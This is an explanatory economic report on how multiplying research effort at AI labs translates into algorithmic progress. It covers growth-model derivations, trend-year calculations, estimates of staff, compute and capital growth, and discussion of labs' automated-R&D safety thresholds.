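# How sensitive projections of AI progress are to multipliers on research effort

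## What it means to multiply research effort

Many forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) start by assuming that research effort will grow by some factor, because companies hire more researchers, buy more computing power or hand research work to AI systems. They then convert that factor into a faster pace of improvement, though the conversion is not straightforward.

Suppose that research effort on AI rises tenfold over ten years. A simple calculation gives as much progress as level effort would produce in 14 to 39 years, depending on a single assumption. That is far less than the century of progress that a tenfold rise might suggest. More realistic calculations can give less than ten years' worth, or runaway progress.

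### Effort, progress and the multipliers

Research effort, written R, is the combined input to AI research. It includes the work of people, computing power for experiments and, most recently, the work of AI systems that write code, run experiments or propose ideas. Experiments need computing power because researchers test an idea largely by training models with and without it and comparing the results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) combines these three inputs into one number, which assumes that they all act on the existing stock of ideas in the same way. This assumption makes it possible to use the historical record of human researchers to predict what AI researchers will do, but it also hides any imbalance between the inputs. If AI labour grows a hundredfold while computing power for experiments stays fixed, the shortage of computing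 power may limit overall research output. Economists describe the strength of this limit with a substitution parameter, ρ. The more negative ρ is, the more the scarcer input limits output.

The chips that train a company's finished model do not count as research effort, because they raise the model's capability directly, regardless of what the researchers have discovered.

The usual measure of progress is algorithmic efficiency, A, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. If a model of a given standard took 100 units of computation last year and takes 50 now, A has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Matching its accuracy at predicting text took 700 times less training computation in 2026, so by that measure A rose 700-fold in seven years, or a little over 2.5-fold a year (own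 arithmetic). They use a threefold yearly rise for their main calculation.

Factors like 700 are easier to understand in trend-years. A trend-year is the progress one year would have brought at the earlier steady pace. If A had been tripling every year, a ninefold rise is two trend-years of progress, whether it takes six months or five years.

An effort multiplier is the factor by which R rises, and it means little without a stated baseline. If effort has always grown by 26% a year and continues to do so, after a decade it will be ten times its starting level but still on its trend. In the worked examples, the tenfold rise is always over the starting level. A labour multiplier applies only to the human and AI work going into research, with computing power for experiments held fixed. A progress multiplier is the factor by which the pace of progress exceeds a stated baseline pace.

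Proofreading shows why effort and progress multipliers differ. If ten people take over a manuscript that one person had been reading alone, the effort multiplier is ten. But they mark many of the same misprints as each other, so they find new ones perhaps three times as fast, which makes the progress multiplier three. By the second day the obvious misprints are gone and the rate drops, although all ten are still reading.

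People who work on AI confuse the two quantities as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a safety threshold that depends on AI "doubling the rate of progress". Readers pointed out that the original wording could mean doubling either the pace of improvement in capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant the pace. The distinction matters because, according to a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), doubling the inputs does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

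### The equation

The standard model makes the pace of improvement depend on how much effort goes in at the moment and on how far the technology has already come. More effort raises the pace, though usually less than proportionally, because people working at the same time duplicate one another. A higher level of technology usually makes the next percentage gain harder to find, because researchers have already taken the easy ones. In symbols:

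dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here dA/dt is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent λ, called the duplication parameter, is an elasticity. It is the percentage by which the pace of progress rises when research effort rises by one per cent and everything else stays fixed. With λ = 1, pace rises in proportion to effort. With λ = 0.5, ten times the effort brings 3.2 times the pace, which is roughly the case of the proofreaders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) uses λ = 0.75 for technology as a whole, so a hundredfold rise in effort brings only about thirty times the pace. The paper calls this effect "stepping on toes".

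The difficulty parameter, β, is easier to read after dividing both sides of the equation by A, which turns the left-hand side into a percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

If β is zero, constant research effort produces the same percentage improvement every year. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage improvement from the same effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this decline "fishing out".

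Dividing λ by β gives the returns to research, r, which is the number of doublings of A per doubling of cumulative research effort. Cumulative effort is the total over time, so 200 people working for a year contribute twice as much as 100 people working for a year (an example from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*). In balanced growth, where effort and algorithmic efficiency both grow at constant percentage rates, r is also the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

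The equation comes from the economics of growth. Around 1990, several economists built models in which research drives growth. These models predicted that an economy with more research would grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. He changed the best-known model, Paul Romer's, so that long-run growth depends on how fast the population grows. In the notation above, Romer's model has λ = 1 and β = 0. Evidence that ideas get harder to find suggests that β is above zero.

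Jones meant the equation to describe the productivity of a whole economy. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes how later researchers applied it to computer hardware, agriculture and medicine, and fits it to computer chess and other software. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI by replacing a nation's technology with algorithmic efficiency.

### A first calculation

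A tenfold rise over ten years is a rise of 26% a year, since 1.26 multiplied by itself ten times is about 10 (own arithmetic, like everything in the table below). Let effort grow smoothly at that rate, and leave out increasing difficulty for now by setting β to zero. The pace of progress is then simply proportional to R^λ. It begins at one trend-year per year and after t years has reached 10^(λt/10). Adding up the pace over the whole decade gives

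trend-years = 10·(10^λ − 1) / (λ·ln 10)

where ln 10, the natural logarithm of 10, is about 2.30.

| λ | Pace at the end of the decade, as a multiple of the starting pace | Progress over the decade, in trend-years | Average progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 39 | 3.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 19 | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 14 | 1.4 |

Constant effort would have produced ten trend-years of progress. Even with no duplication, a tenfold rise in effort only roughly quadruples the decade's progress, because effort reaches ten times its starting level only on the last day. If it had jumped tenfold on the first day and stayed there, the three results would be 100, 32 and 20 trend-years. A projection that specifies only "ten times the effort" omits the timing of the increase, which considerably affects the result.

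Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider a reduction in effort in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They write that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer human researchers than today. If all research effort fell to a tenth, the equation would give about a third of the present pace at λ = 0.5 and about half at λ = 0.3 (own arithmetic). Anyone who expects a much steeper fall is implicitly assuming a higher λ, at least for cuts.

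The table sets β to zero, which means that progress gets no harder as A grows. If A has been tripling every year, 39 trend-years would multiply it by about four billion billion (own arithmetic), and it is hard to believe that the last tripling would be as easy as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress, across the whole economy, into ten years. With λ = 0.75, effort must jump 21.5-fold at once to make progress ten times faster. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, effort must then grow by about 40% a year. That multiplies it by nearly 30 over the decade, for a total increase of some 600-fold. Their value of β, 2.4, comes from economy-wide productivity and need not hold for AI, but in their calculation rising difficulty adds more to the required effort than duplication does.

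Difficulty is also why the answer can fall below ten trend-years. If past progress relied on effort growing much faster than 26% a year, growth of 26% will not sustain even the old pace. This is plausible because Cunningham and colleagues assume that effort at the leading AI companies has lately tripled every year, which would bring a tenfold rise in about two years (own arithmetic). The answer can grow explosively because better AI systems add to research effort, R, which speeds up further progress. If this feedback is strong enough, it produces self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human researchers or computing power.

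### What depends on the answer

Forecast dates depend on the ratio of λ to β. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the same equation to project the length of tasks AI systems will be able to complete, measured by the time a person would need. In that projection, the ratio multiplies the growth of research inputs, so halving it halves what research contributes to the forecast and delays the projected date at which AI can do month-long projects.

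AI companies have written progress multipliers into their safety rules. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, sustained or expected, that is plausibly due in large part to the automation of research. In its worked example, training computation and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, for a ninefold combined gain. Doubling the pace would make that 81-fold. If computation still only triples, algorithmic efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one. With β at zero, that takes three times the research effort at λ = 1, nine times at λ = 0.5 and nearly forty times at λ = 0.3 (own arithmetic). The effort needed to reach the threshold therefore depends heavily on λ, which does not appear in the policy.

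On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a filing for its share offering that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), rather than on anything observed in current models. A day earlier the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, but the one in the filing is a projection, so it is subject to all the uncertainty about how research effort affects the pace of progress. METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, had access to unpublished company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed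 the early-warning line.

OpenAI set its own red line at a fivefold speed-up. The forum post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises it as too permissive and as impossible to measure, because OpenAI never defined the "generational improvement" that is supposed to arrive five times faster. The second criticism is more serious, because nobody can check a progress multiplier without a unit of progress. The red line may also change. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework that contains it.

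Governments also have to convert research effort into expected progress, but with less information. If a tenfold rise in effort yields 14 trend-years in a decade, legislators can respond at roughly their usual speed. Chan and colleagues argue that if it sets off self-sustaining acceleration, legislators will have to prepare measures in advance, because progress would outpace normal policymaking. The researchers want policymakers to consider making AI companies report, among other things, how they divide research spending among people, computing power for experiments and computing power for AI systems that do research. These are the three parts of R, and outsiders can't estimate the returns to research well without those figures.

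## Measuring research effort and judging whether a tenfold rise is plausible

AI companies publish few figures on their research, so forecasters estimate research effort from staff counts, chip sales, power capacity and press reports. By most of these estimates, effort at the leading laboratories is growing between twofold and fourfold a year. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because forecasters disagree about what to count.

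### What to count

The simplest measure of research effort is headcount, the only one Tadepalli (2026) uses in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, headcount grew about 2.3-fold a year at OpenAI and 2.4-fold a year across AI laboratories. To allow for error, Tadepalli simulates annual growth rates from 1.9-fold to 3.2-fold.

Staff counts can include people who do no research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses counts from the data company PitchBook, which does not separate researchers and engineers from operations and product staff. This does not affect the growth rate if researchers remain a constant share of the total, as the paper assumes. That share may now be falling. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, noticed that the laboratories' job postings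 had increased, most strongly in technical roles helping clients to deploy AI. Postings show only which jobs a company wants to fill, so they are weak evidence about its existing staff.

Sources disagree about how fast total staff at AI companies has grown. The forum post *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives yearly staff growth of 2-fold at OpenAI, 2.4-fold at Anthropic and 1.4-fold at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI's staff data, which come from media reports, imply 1.7-fold at OpenAI and 3-fold at Anthropic. Market research companies often report higher numbers than the media do, and the post's author could not explain why. High growth rates are also partly due to small starting numbers. The Information reported that Anthropic went from 85 people to 300 in one early year, more than tripling its staff.

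A simple headcount treats all researchers as interchangeable. Tadepalli points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. A quality-adjusted headcount gives more weight to more productive people, and economists usually base the weights on pay. Pay is a doubtful guide when companies are bidding for the same few people, as in 2025, when Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages. If a researcher's pay doubles because two companies want her, a pay-weighted count doubles her measured effort even though her work hasn't changed.

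Another approach estimates the growth of research effort as the growth of total research spending minus the growth of input prices. Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, because the price of computing power falls quickly while wages do not. Epoch AI publishes part of the data such an index would need, the inflation-adjusted performance per dollar of AI chips sold in each quarter. But Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their chips, and rental prices can rise when chips are scarce, even while the performance per dollar of chips on sale improves. A company that triples its spending gets 3.9 times the computing power if performance per dollar improves by 30%. If the hourly price of the same chips rises by 30%, as it did in early 2026, the company gets only 2.3 times as much (own arithmetic).

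Counting computing power directly avoids the problem of prices. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100s. The count leaves out people, and it includes chips that serve customers or train finished models, two uses that are not part of research effort.

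Estimates of the share of computation spent on research vary widely. Whitfill and Wu rely on a press report that OpenAI spent one dollar on research computation for every three on training in 2024, and they apply that ratio to four companies in every year from 2014. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024, 10% of OpenAI's research and development computation went to final training runs and 90% to experiments, meaning training that did not directly affect the weights of a public product. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of models. The ratio of experiments to final training at OpenAI is 1 to 3 in the first estimate and 9 to 1 in the second, a 27-fold difference (own arithmetic).

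A constant error of that kind cancels out of a growth rate, but a change in the share of computing power used for research does not. If a laboratory moves chips from experiments to serving customers, its total computing power can rise while its research computing power stays flat. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage of computing power is likely soon if present trends continue, particularly for long-running work by AI agents.

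### Whose effort to count

A single laboratory can grow by taking resources from others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre holding the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, from Elon Musk's xAI. The deal moved computing power from xAI to Anthropic without increasing the field's total. The same is true when a researcher changes employers.

Counting the leading laboratories together removes these transfers but leaves out much AI work. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The other chips run other companies' models, recommend posts and advertisements, and serve fields such as biology and robotics, and some are also used for AI research.

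In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) measure research effort across the whole field over several decades by counting Americans in computing occupations and using official statistics on investment in computers. They assume that AI research receives a constant fraction of all computing power, but they give a reason to doubt this. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 and 18% in 2022. If AI's fraction of computing power rose anything like that fast, their measure understates the recent growth in effort.

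Whose research effort to count depends on the forecast. A company's next model depends heavily on that company's staff and chips, while progress at the frontier over ten years draws on ideas from many places. Forecasters should use the same measure throughout. If they estimate the returns to research from headcount and then project a tenfold rise in computing power, they have changed the meaning of R partway through the calculation.

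### Combining people and computing power

Staff and chips have no common unit, so forecasters combine their growth rates instead. Cunningham and colleagues weight each input's growth by its share of research spending:

g_R = Σ (S_i · g_i)

Here g_R is the growth rate of research effort, g_i is the growth rate of input i, and S_i is the fraction of the research budget spent on that input. Each growth rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so rates can be added across years.

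The correct weight for each input is its elasticity. If 1% more computing power raises research effort by 0.6%, computing power should have a weight of 0.6. Nobody has measured these elasticities well, but a laboratory's budget gives an indirect estimate. Suppose a laboratory wants to do a given amount of research as cheaply as possible. It will shift money between researchers and chips until the last dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. If it then spends twice as much on chips as on researchers, increasing chips by 1% costs twice as much as increasing researchers by 1%, so the extra chips must also add twice as much research.

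The weights must also add up to one, so that doubling every input doubles R, a property economists call constant returns to scale. Cunningham and colleagues can assume this without losing generality because R is an index with no natural unit. Losses from duplicated work enter later, through λ.

Companies may misjudge what their researchers and chips are worth, but Cunningham and colleagues note that the spending shares still show what the companies believe. Shortages cause a different error. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that even record investment was not buying enough computing power to meet demand. A laboratory that can't get all the chips it would buy at the going price spends less on them than their value to its research would justify, so its budget gives computing power too little weight.

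In the worked example, staff grow 2.3-fold a year and receive a third of spending, and computing power grows 3.3-fold and receives two-thirds (own arithmetic):

g_R = (1/3)·ln 2.3 + (2/3)·ln 3.3 = 0.28 + 0.80 = 1.07

A growth rate of 1.07 means that effort rises about 2.9-fold a year. The one-third share comes from a 2024 estimate of how much of the cost of training leading models went to researchers' salaries. A more recent figure would be better, but outsiders lack the data. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, but could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other costs.

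The weight given to staff has little effect here because both inputs are growing quickly. Douglas and Verstyuk find that payroll accounts for about 80% of the value added by American research and development organisations. Giving staff that weight lowers growth in the example from 2.9-fold to 2.5-fold (own arithmetic).

The weights matter far more when one input grows much faster than the other. Douglas and Verstyuk find that, over the long run, computing resources doubled about every two years, while the field's output of papers and patents doubled only every ten. They attribute the gap to the small weight on computing power, 0.2. With that weight and no growth in staff, effort doubles every ten years if computing power doubles every two. With a weight of two-thirds, effort doubles every three years and rises tenfold in a decade (own arithmetic). A historical study and a forecast with different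 weights can therefore produce different growth rates for effort from the same data on chips.

The example also leaves out AI systems as a separate input, because no laboratory has published what share of its research budget goes to them. This omission was harmless in 2023 but matters more now, because OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents (AI systems that write and run code) has been doubling roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

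### How fast effort has grown

OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, so computing power grew roughly fourfold a year. It grew faster than power capacity because newer chips perform more operations per watt. Figures for the other laboratories are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025.

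Nobody has yet published multi-year figures for research spending. The closest substitute is total spending on computing power, which includes the computing power used to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has been growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing power and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

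Growth is slower for the world as a whole. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity of all AI chips had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is the figure in the worked example. According to later data, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy the H100 after ChatGPT's success, but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI also found signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

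Slower sales growth takes time to affect the total stock. When the stock is small, one strong year of sales can multiply it several times. If sales then keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth gradually approaches that rate. This seems to be happening, since Epoch AI's figures published in November 2026 show total capacity growing 2.6-fold over the latest year. Replacing 3.3 with 2.6 in the worked example lowers the growth of effort from 2.9-fold to 2.5-fold a year. Using OpenAI's fourfold growth raises it to 3.3-fold (own arithmetic).

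Research effort in most of the economy grows far more slowly, and the worked examples use a round 4% a year. The table shows this report's calculation of how long a tenfold rise would take at each rate (ln 10 divided by the yearly growth rate).

| Measure | Growth a year | Years to a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | 4-fold | 1.7 |
| OpenAI's spending on computing power | 3-fold | 2.1 |
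| Research effort in the worked example | 2.9-fold | 2.1 |
| World AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 2.4 |
| AI chip sales since 2024, in computing power | 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 2.8 |
| Google DeepMind's staff | 1.4-fold | 6.8 |
| Tenfold over a decade | 26% | 10 |
| Research effort in the wider economy | 4% | 58 |

A tenfold rise over ten years would therefore mean that research effort at the leading AI laboratories grew at about a fifth of its recent rate. In most other fields, effort would have to grow at nearly six times the usual rate. At 4% a year, effort in those fields would rise by only about half in a decade (own arithmetic).

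### Whether the growth can last ten years

Ten more years of 2.9-fold annual growth would multiply research effort about 46,000 times (own arithmetic). That would require more people, chips, electricity and money than the world could plausibly supply without an enormous change in its economy, whereas a tenfold rise would need far less of each.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* projects that OpenAI will have about 7,400 employees in 2027 and Anthropic about 14,000 if Epoch AI's staff figures continue on trend. A tenfold rise would bring them to 74,000 and 140,000 employees, which is within the range of today's large technology companies. The post's author expects staff growth to meet no hard limit before 2033. Epoch AI's figures make that hard to accept for Anthropic, because a workforce of 14,000 that triples every year would reach ten million by 2033 (own arithmetic). Well before then,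 the company would have to hire people with much less aptitude for research, and headcount would overstate the gain in effort.

Epoch AI found that the shortages in chip production in 2025 were in advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, and in high-bandwidth memory, rather than in the processors themselves. Such shortages can delay growth for a year or two, but manufacturers can build more capacity. The leading laboratories can also grow for a while by taking a larger share of existing chips. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI computing power and increase it fourfold each year, while the world total triples each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow no faster than world production.

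Effort could still rise tenfold with much slower growth in computing power. AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. If that continued, a constant yearly budget would buy nearly 14 times as much computing power after a decade. With computing power weighted at two-thirds, staff would then need to grow only about fivefold, or 18% a year, for total effort to rise tenfold (own arithmetic). This assumes that the weights stay the same for ten years, but they may change if chips become plentiful and good researchers remain scarce.

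Electricity follows a similar pattern. OpenAI's computing power per watt rose by about a third a year between 2023 and 2025. If that pace continued, its computing power could rise tenfold in eight years with no more electricity. The improvement came partly from replacing an older generation of chips, so it may not last. But even at half that pace, the extra power needed for a tenfold rise would be modest compared with what OpenAI already plans. The company's internal forecasts put its capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If OpenAI instead tripled its power capacity every year for ten years, as it did in 2024 and 2025, it would need more than 100,000 gigawatts (own arithmetic). All the AI computing in the world now uses tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

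Capital is a tighter limit on growth at recent rates. Axios put the 2026 capital spending of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, at nearly $700 billion. Part of that pays for future capacity and upkeep of existing systems. Spending on AI infrastructure by all companies is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1% of world output. Hyperscalers have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year. If spending by all companies grew at that rate for five more years, it would reach about $14 trillion a year, more than a tenth of the present world economy (own arithmetic). Hyperscalers' spending is already near the limit of what their own income can fund. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

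Outside investors can, for a time, fund spending that a company's profits can't cover. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case because its plans for new data centres go far beyond what its profits could pay for. The analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth of computing power at the frontier. But investors provide the money because they expect future revenue, so AI companies eventually have to earn that revenue.

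Local opposition has so far had a limited effect on the industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local resistance, and that cancellations over three years came to $85 billion. That is about an eighth of what the hyperscalers expected to spend in 2026 alone (own arithmetic), and a developer turned away from one town can often build in another. Opposition could increase as data centres spread. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that even minor obstacles to releasing new models would slow revenue, and therefore purchases of computing power.

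### The case for continued growth and the case for a slowdown

Rising revenue is the best argument for continued rapid growth in research effort. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. This growth sped up as the companies got larger, when growth usually slows. The money pays for chips, which support better models and more revenue. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, three times as much as the year before. AI systems that do research could also raise effort without new staff.

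You and Bye also consider a less dramatic explanation. Coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025, and the resulting surge in revenue growth may slow as the market fills, much as OpenAI's growth slowed after the initial rush to ChatGPT. They see tentative signs of this within 2026, since the two companies nearly doubled their revenue in the first quarter and then took about four months to double it again. In any case, the trend can't continue for long in an economy that otherwise stays the same. If frontier AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years.

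Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion from the supply of chips. Once the leading laboratories use most of the world's AI computing power, fourfold annual growth in frontier computing power would require total capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be feasible only if AI were already making the whole economy grow much faster. Otherwise, growth in frontier computing power should slow within a few years, though it could continue because even a constant budget adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

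The evidence for a slowdown is the stronger of the two over a full decade, but it is not evidence against a tenfold rise. If research effort grew 2.9-fold a year for two more years, it would multiply by 8.6, and would then need to grow by only 2% a year over the remaining eight years (own arithmetic). The leading laboratories would miss a tenfold rise only if growth slowed sharply almost immediately and did not recover, for example because investors lost confidence before revenue could replace their funding.

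A tenfold rise is therefore plausible for AI, and probably a cautious assumption for the leading laboratories. On present evidence, most of the increase would probably come in the first few years rather than at a steady 26% a year.

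## Calculating what a tenfold rise does to progress

The first calculation gave 14 to 39 trend-years of progress for a tenfold rise in effort, but it set the difficulty parameter β to zero. When β is above zero, the same rise brings less progress, and how much less depends on how fast effort was growing before the decade began. In a field where effort had grown by 4% a year, a tenfold rise yields roughly 16 to 24 trend-years. In AI, where effort at the leading companies has roughly tripled each year, it yields about four, less than half what the old trend would have brought.

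### Solving the equation

The standard equation for the pace of improvement is

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Suppose that effort follows a path set from outside, for example by budgets. The equation then has an exact solution. Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) collects everything that involves A on the left:

A^(β−1)·dA/dt = δ·R^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β, divided by β. Multiplying by β and adding up over time, from a starting level A₀, gives

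A^β = A₀^β + βδ∫R^λ dt

The integral is the total research done over the period, after losses to duplication. Erdil and colleagues, who derive the same solution, describe effort as a "time scaling factor". If progress is measured by A^β, extra effort has the same effect as making time pass faster. With λ = 0.5, one year at four times the usual effort produces as much progress as two years at the usual effort.

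Progress in A itself is slower, because each doubling of A takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. In the simplest case, β, λ, δ and A₀ are all 1 and effort stays at one unit, so A is 1 + t. It reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three and 8 after seven, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last. With β = 0.2, each doubling would take only 15% longer than the last (own arithmetic). In both cases A keeps growing, but at a falling percentage rate. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that a constant number of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth.

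### Why steady progress needs growing effort

The percentage growth rate of A, written g_A, is δ·R^λ·A^(−β). Growing effort pushes this rate up, by λ·g_R a year, where g_R is the growth rate of effort. Growing difficulty pulls it down, by β·g_A a year. In balanced growth the two cancel:

λ·g_R = β·g_A, so g_A = (λ/β)·g_R = r·g_R

Progress at a constant percentage rate therefore requires research effort to grow at a constant percentage rate. If effort stays level, progress slows.

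Computer chips are the standard example. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year for decades. Jones (2021) reports in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that research effort on chips grew 18-fold between the early 1970s and the 2010s, and the industry needed that increase to keep the same pace. If the research had not become harder and researchers had not duplicated each other's work, chip density would have been growing 18 times as fast by the 2010s.

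The rule also shows how past progress can depend on growth in effort that can't continue. In Jones's rough accounting for the United States since the 1950s, new ideas added about 1% a year to income per person. He assumes returns of one-third, which implies that effort grew by 3% a year. One percentage point came from a growing labour force and two from a rising share of people doing research. That share can't rise for ever, and when it levels off, the growth from ideas should eventually fall by two-thirds.

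*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* applies the rule to AI. The paper treats computing power for experiments as the only research input, so halving its growth halves the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Growth in training computation also halves, so the length of tasks that AI systems can complete grows half as fast. Using OpenAI's spending forecasts instead of the past trend, the paper projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033 rather than 2029. Leaving out researchers makes little difference to the result. When the paper includes them and lets their number keep growing at its old rate, halving the growth of computing power slows progress by about 45% instead of 50%.

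### Progress in trend-years

The solution above gives the level of A, but it contains δ and β, which are hard to measure. Converting the answer into trend-years removes both.

Let g₀ be the rate at which effort grew before the decade, and set R to 1 at the start. If the field was in balanced growth, A was growing at λ·g₀/β. According to the original equation, it was also growing at δ·A₀^(−β). These two expressions must be equal, so βδ = λ·g₀·A₀^β. Substituting this into the solution and dividing by A₀^β gives

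(A/A₀)^β = 1 + λ·g₀·∫R^λ dt

Taking logarithms and dividing by β gives the total growth of A over the period. One trend-year is growth of λ·g₀/β, so the last step is to divide by that amount:

trend-years = ln(1 + λ·g₀·∫R^λ dt) / (λ·g₀)

The difficulty parameter, β, cancels out because a high β slows future progress but also slowed the past progress that defines a trend-year. The number of trend-years therefore depends on λ and g₀, and not on the returns to research, r. Two forecasters who disagree about r should still agree on that number if they agree on λ and past effort.

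They would disagree about A itself. Suppose that effort had tripled every year and λ is 1, so that a tenfold rise over the next decade brings 3.4 trend-years of progress. If r is 1, algorithmic efficiency had also been tripling every year, and 3.4 trend-years multiply it by 44. If r is 2, it had been rising ninefold every year, and they multiply it by about 1,900 (own arithmetic). In practice, a forecaster would observe the past growth of A directly and multiply it by the number of trend-years.

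The formula gives sensible results in two special cases. If effort continues on its old trend, ten years produce exactly ten trend-years of progress, whatever λ is. If g₀ is close to zero, the formula reduces to the integral of R^λ, which is the first calculation. That calculation's result of 39 trend-years is therefore right only for a field that had been progressing steadily without growth in effort.

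The formula requires past growth to have been balanced, because otherwise g₀ does not determine how fast A was growing. It also requires that effort not respond to progress during the period. The solution for A^β holds for any path of effort, but a forecaster can't write the path down in advance if it depends on the progress being forecast. Ord notes that effort did respond to progress in Jones's original account, where better technology supported a larger population, which could supply more researchers. That feedback took generations, but AI systems that do research could shorten it considerably.

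### A tenfold rise spread over ten years

For a smooth tenfold rise, the integral of R^λ over the decade is the same as in the first calculation, 39.1 for λ = 1 and 18.8 for λ = 0.5. The table gives the formula's results with these values for a field whose effort had grown by 4% a year (g₀ = 0.04) and for one whose effort had tripled every year (g₀ = ln 3, or 1.10). It also gives the results if effort stays flat for the decade. All figures are this report's own calculations.

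| Earlier growth of effort | λ | Trend-years if effort stays flat | Trend-years if effort rises tenfold | Pace at the end of the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% a year | 1 | 8.4 | 23.5 | 3.9 |
| 4% a year | 0.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 2.3 |
| Tripled every year | 1 | 2.3 | 3.4 | 0.23 |
| Tripled every year | 0.5 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 0.28 |

The last column gives the pace in trend-years per year, so 1 is the old pace.

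In the field with slow growth, the result is roughly what one would expect. A tenfold rise in effort makes progress about two and a half times as fast on average if there is no duplication, and about one and a half times as fast if λ is 0.5. Progress is still accelerating at the end of the decade. If effort kept growing at 26% a year, progress would eventually settle at nearly six times its old pace, because effort would be growing nearly six times as fast as before.

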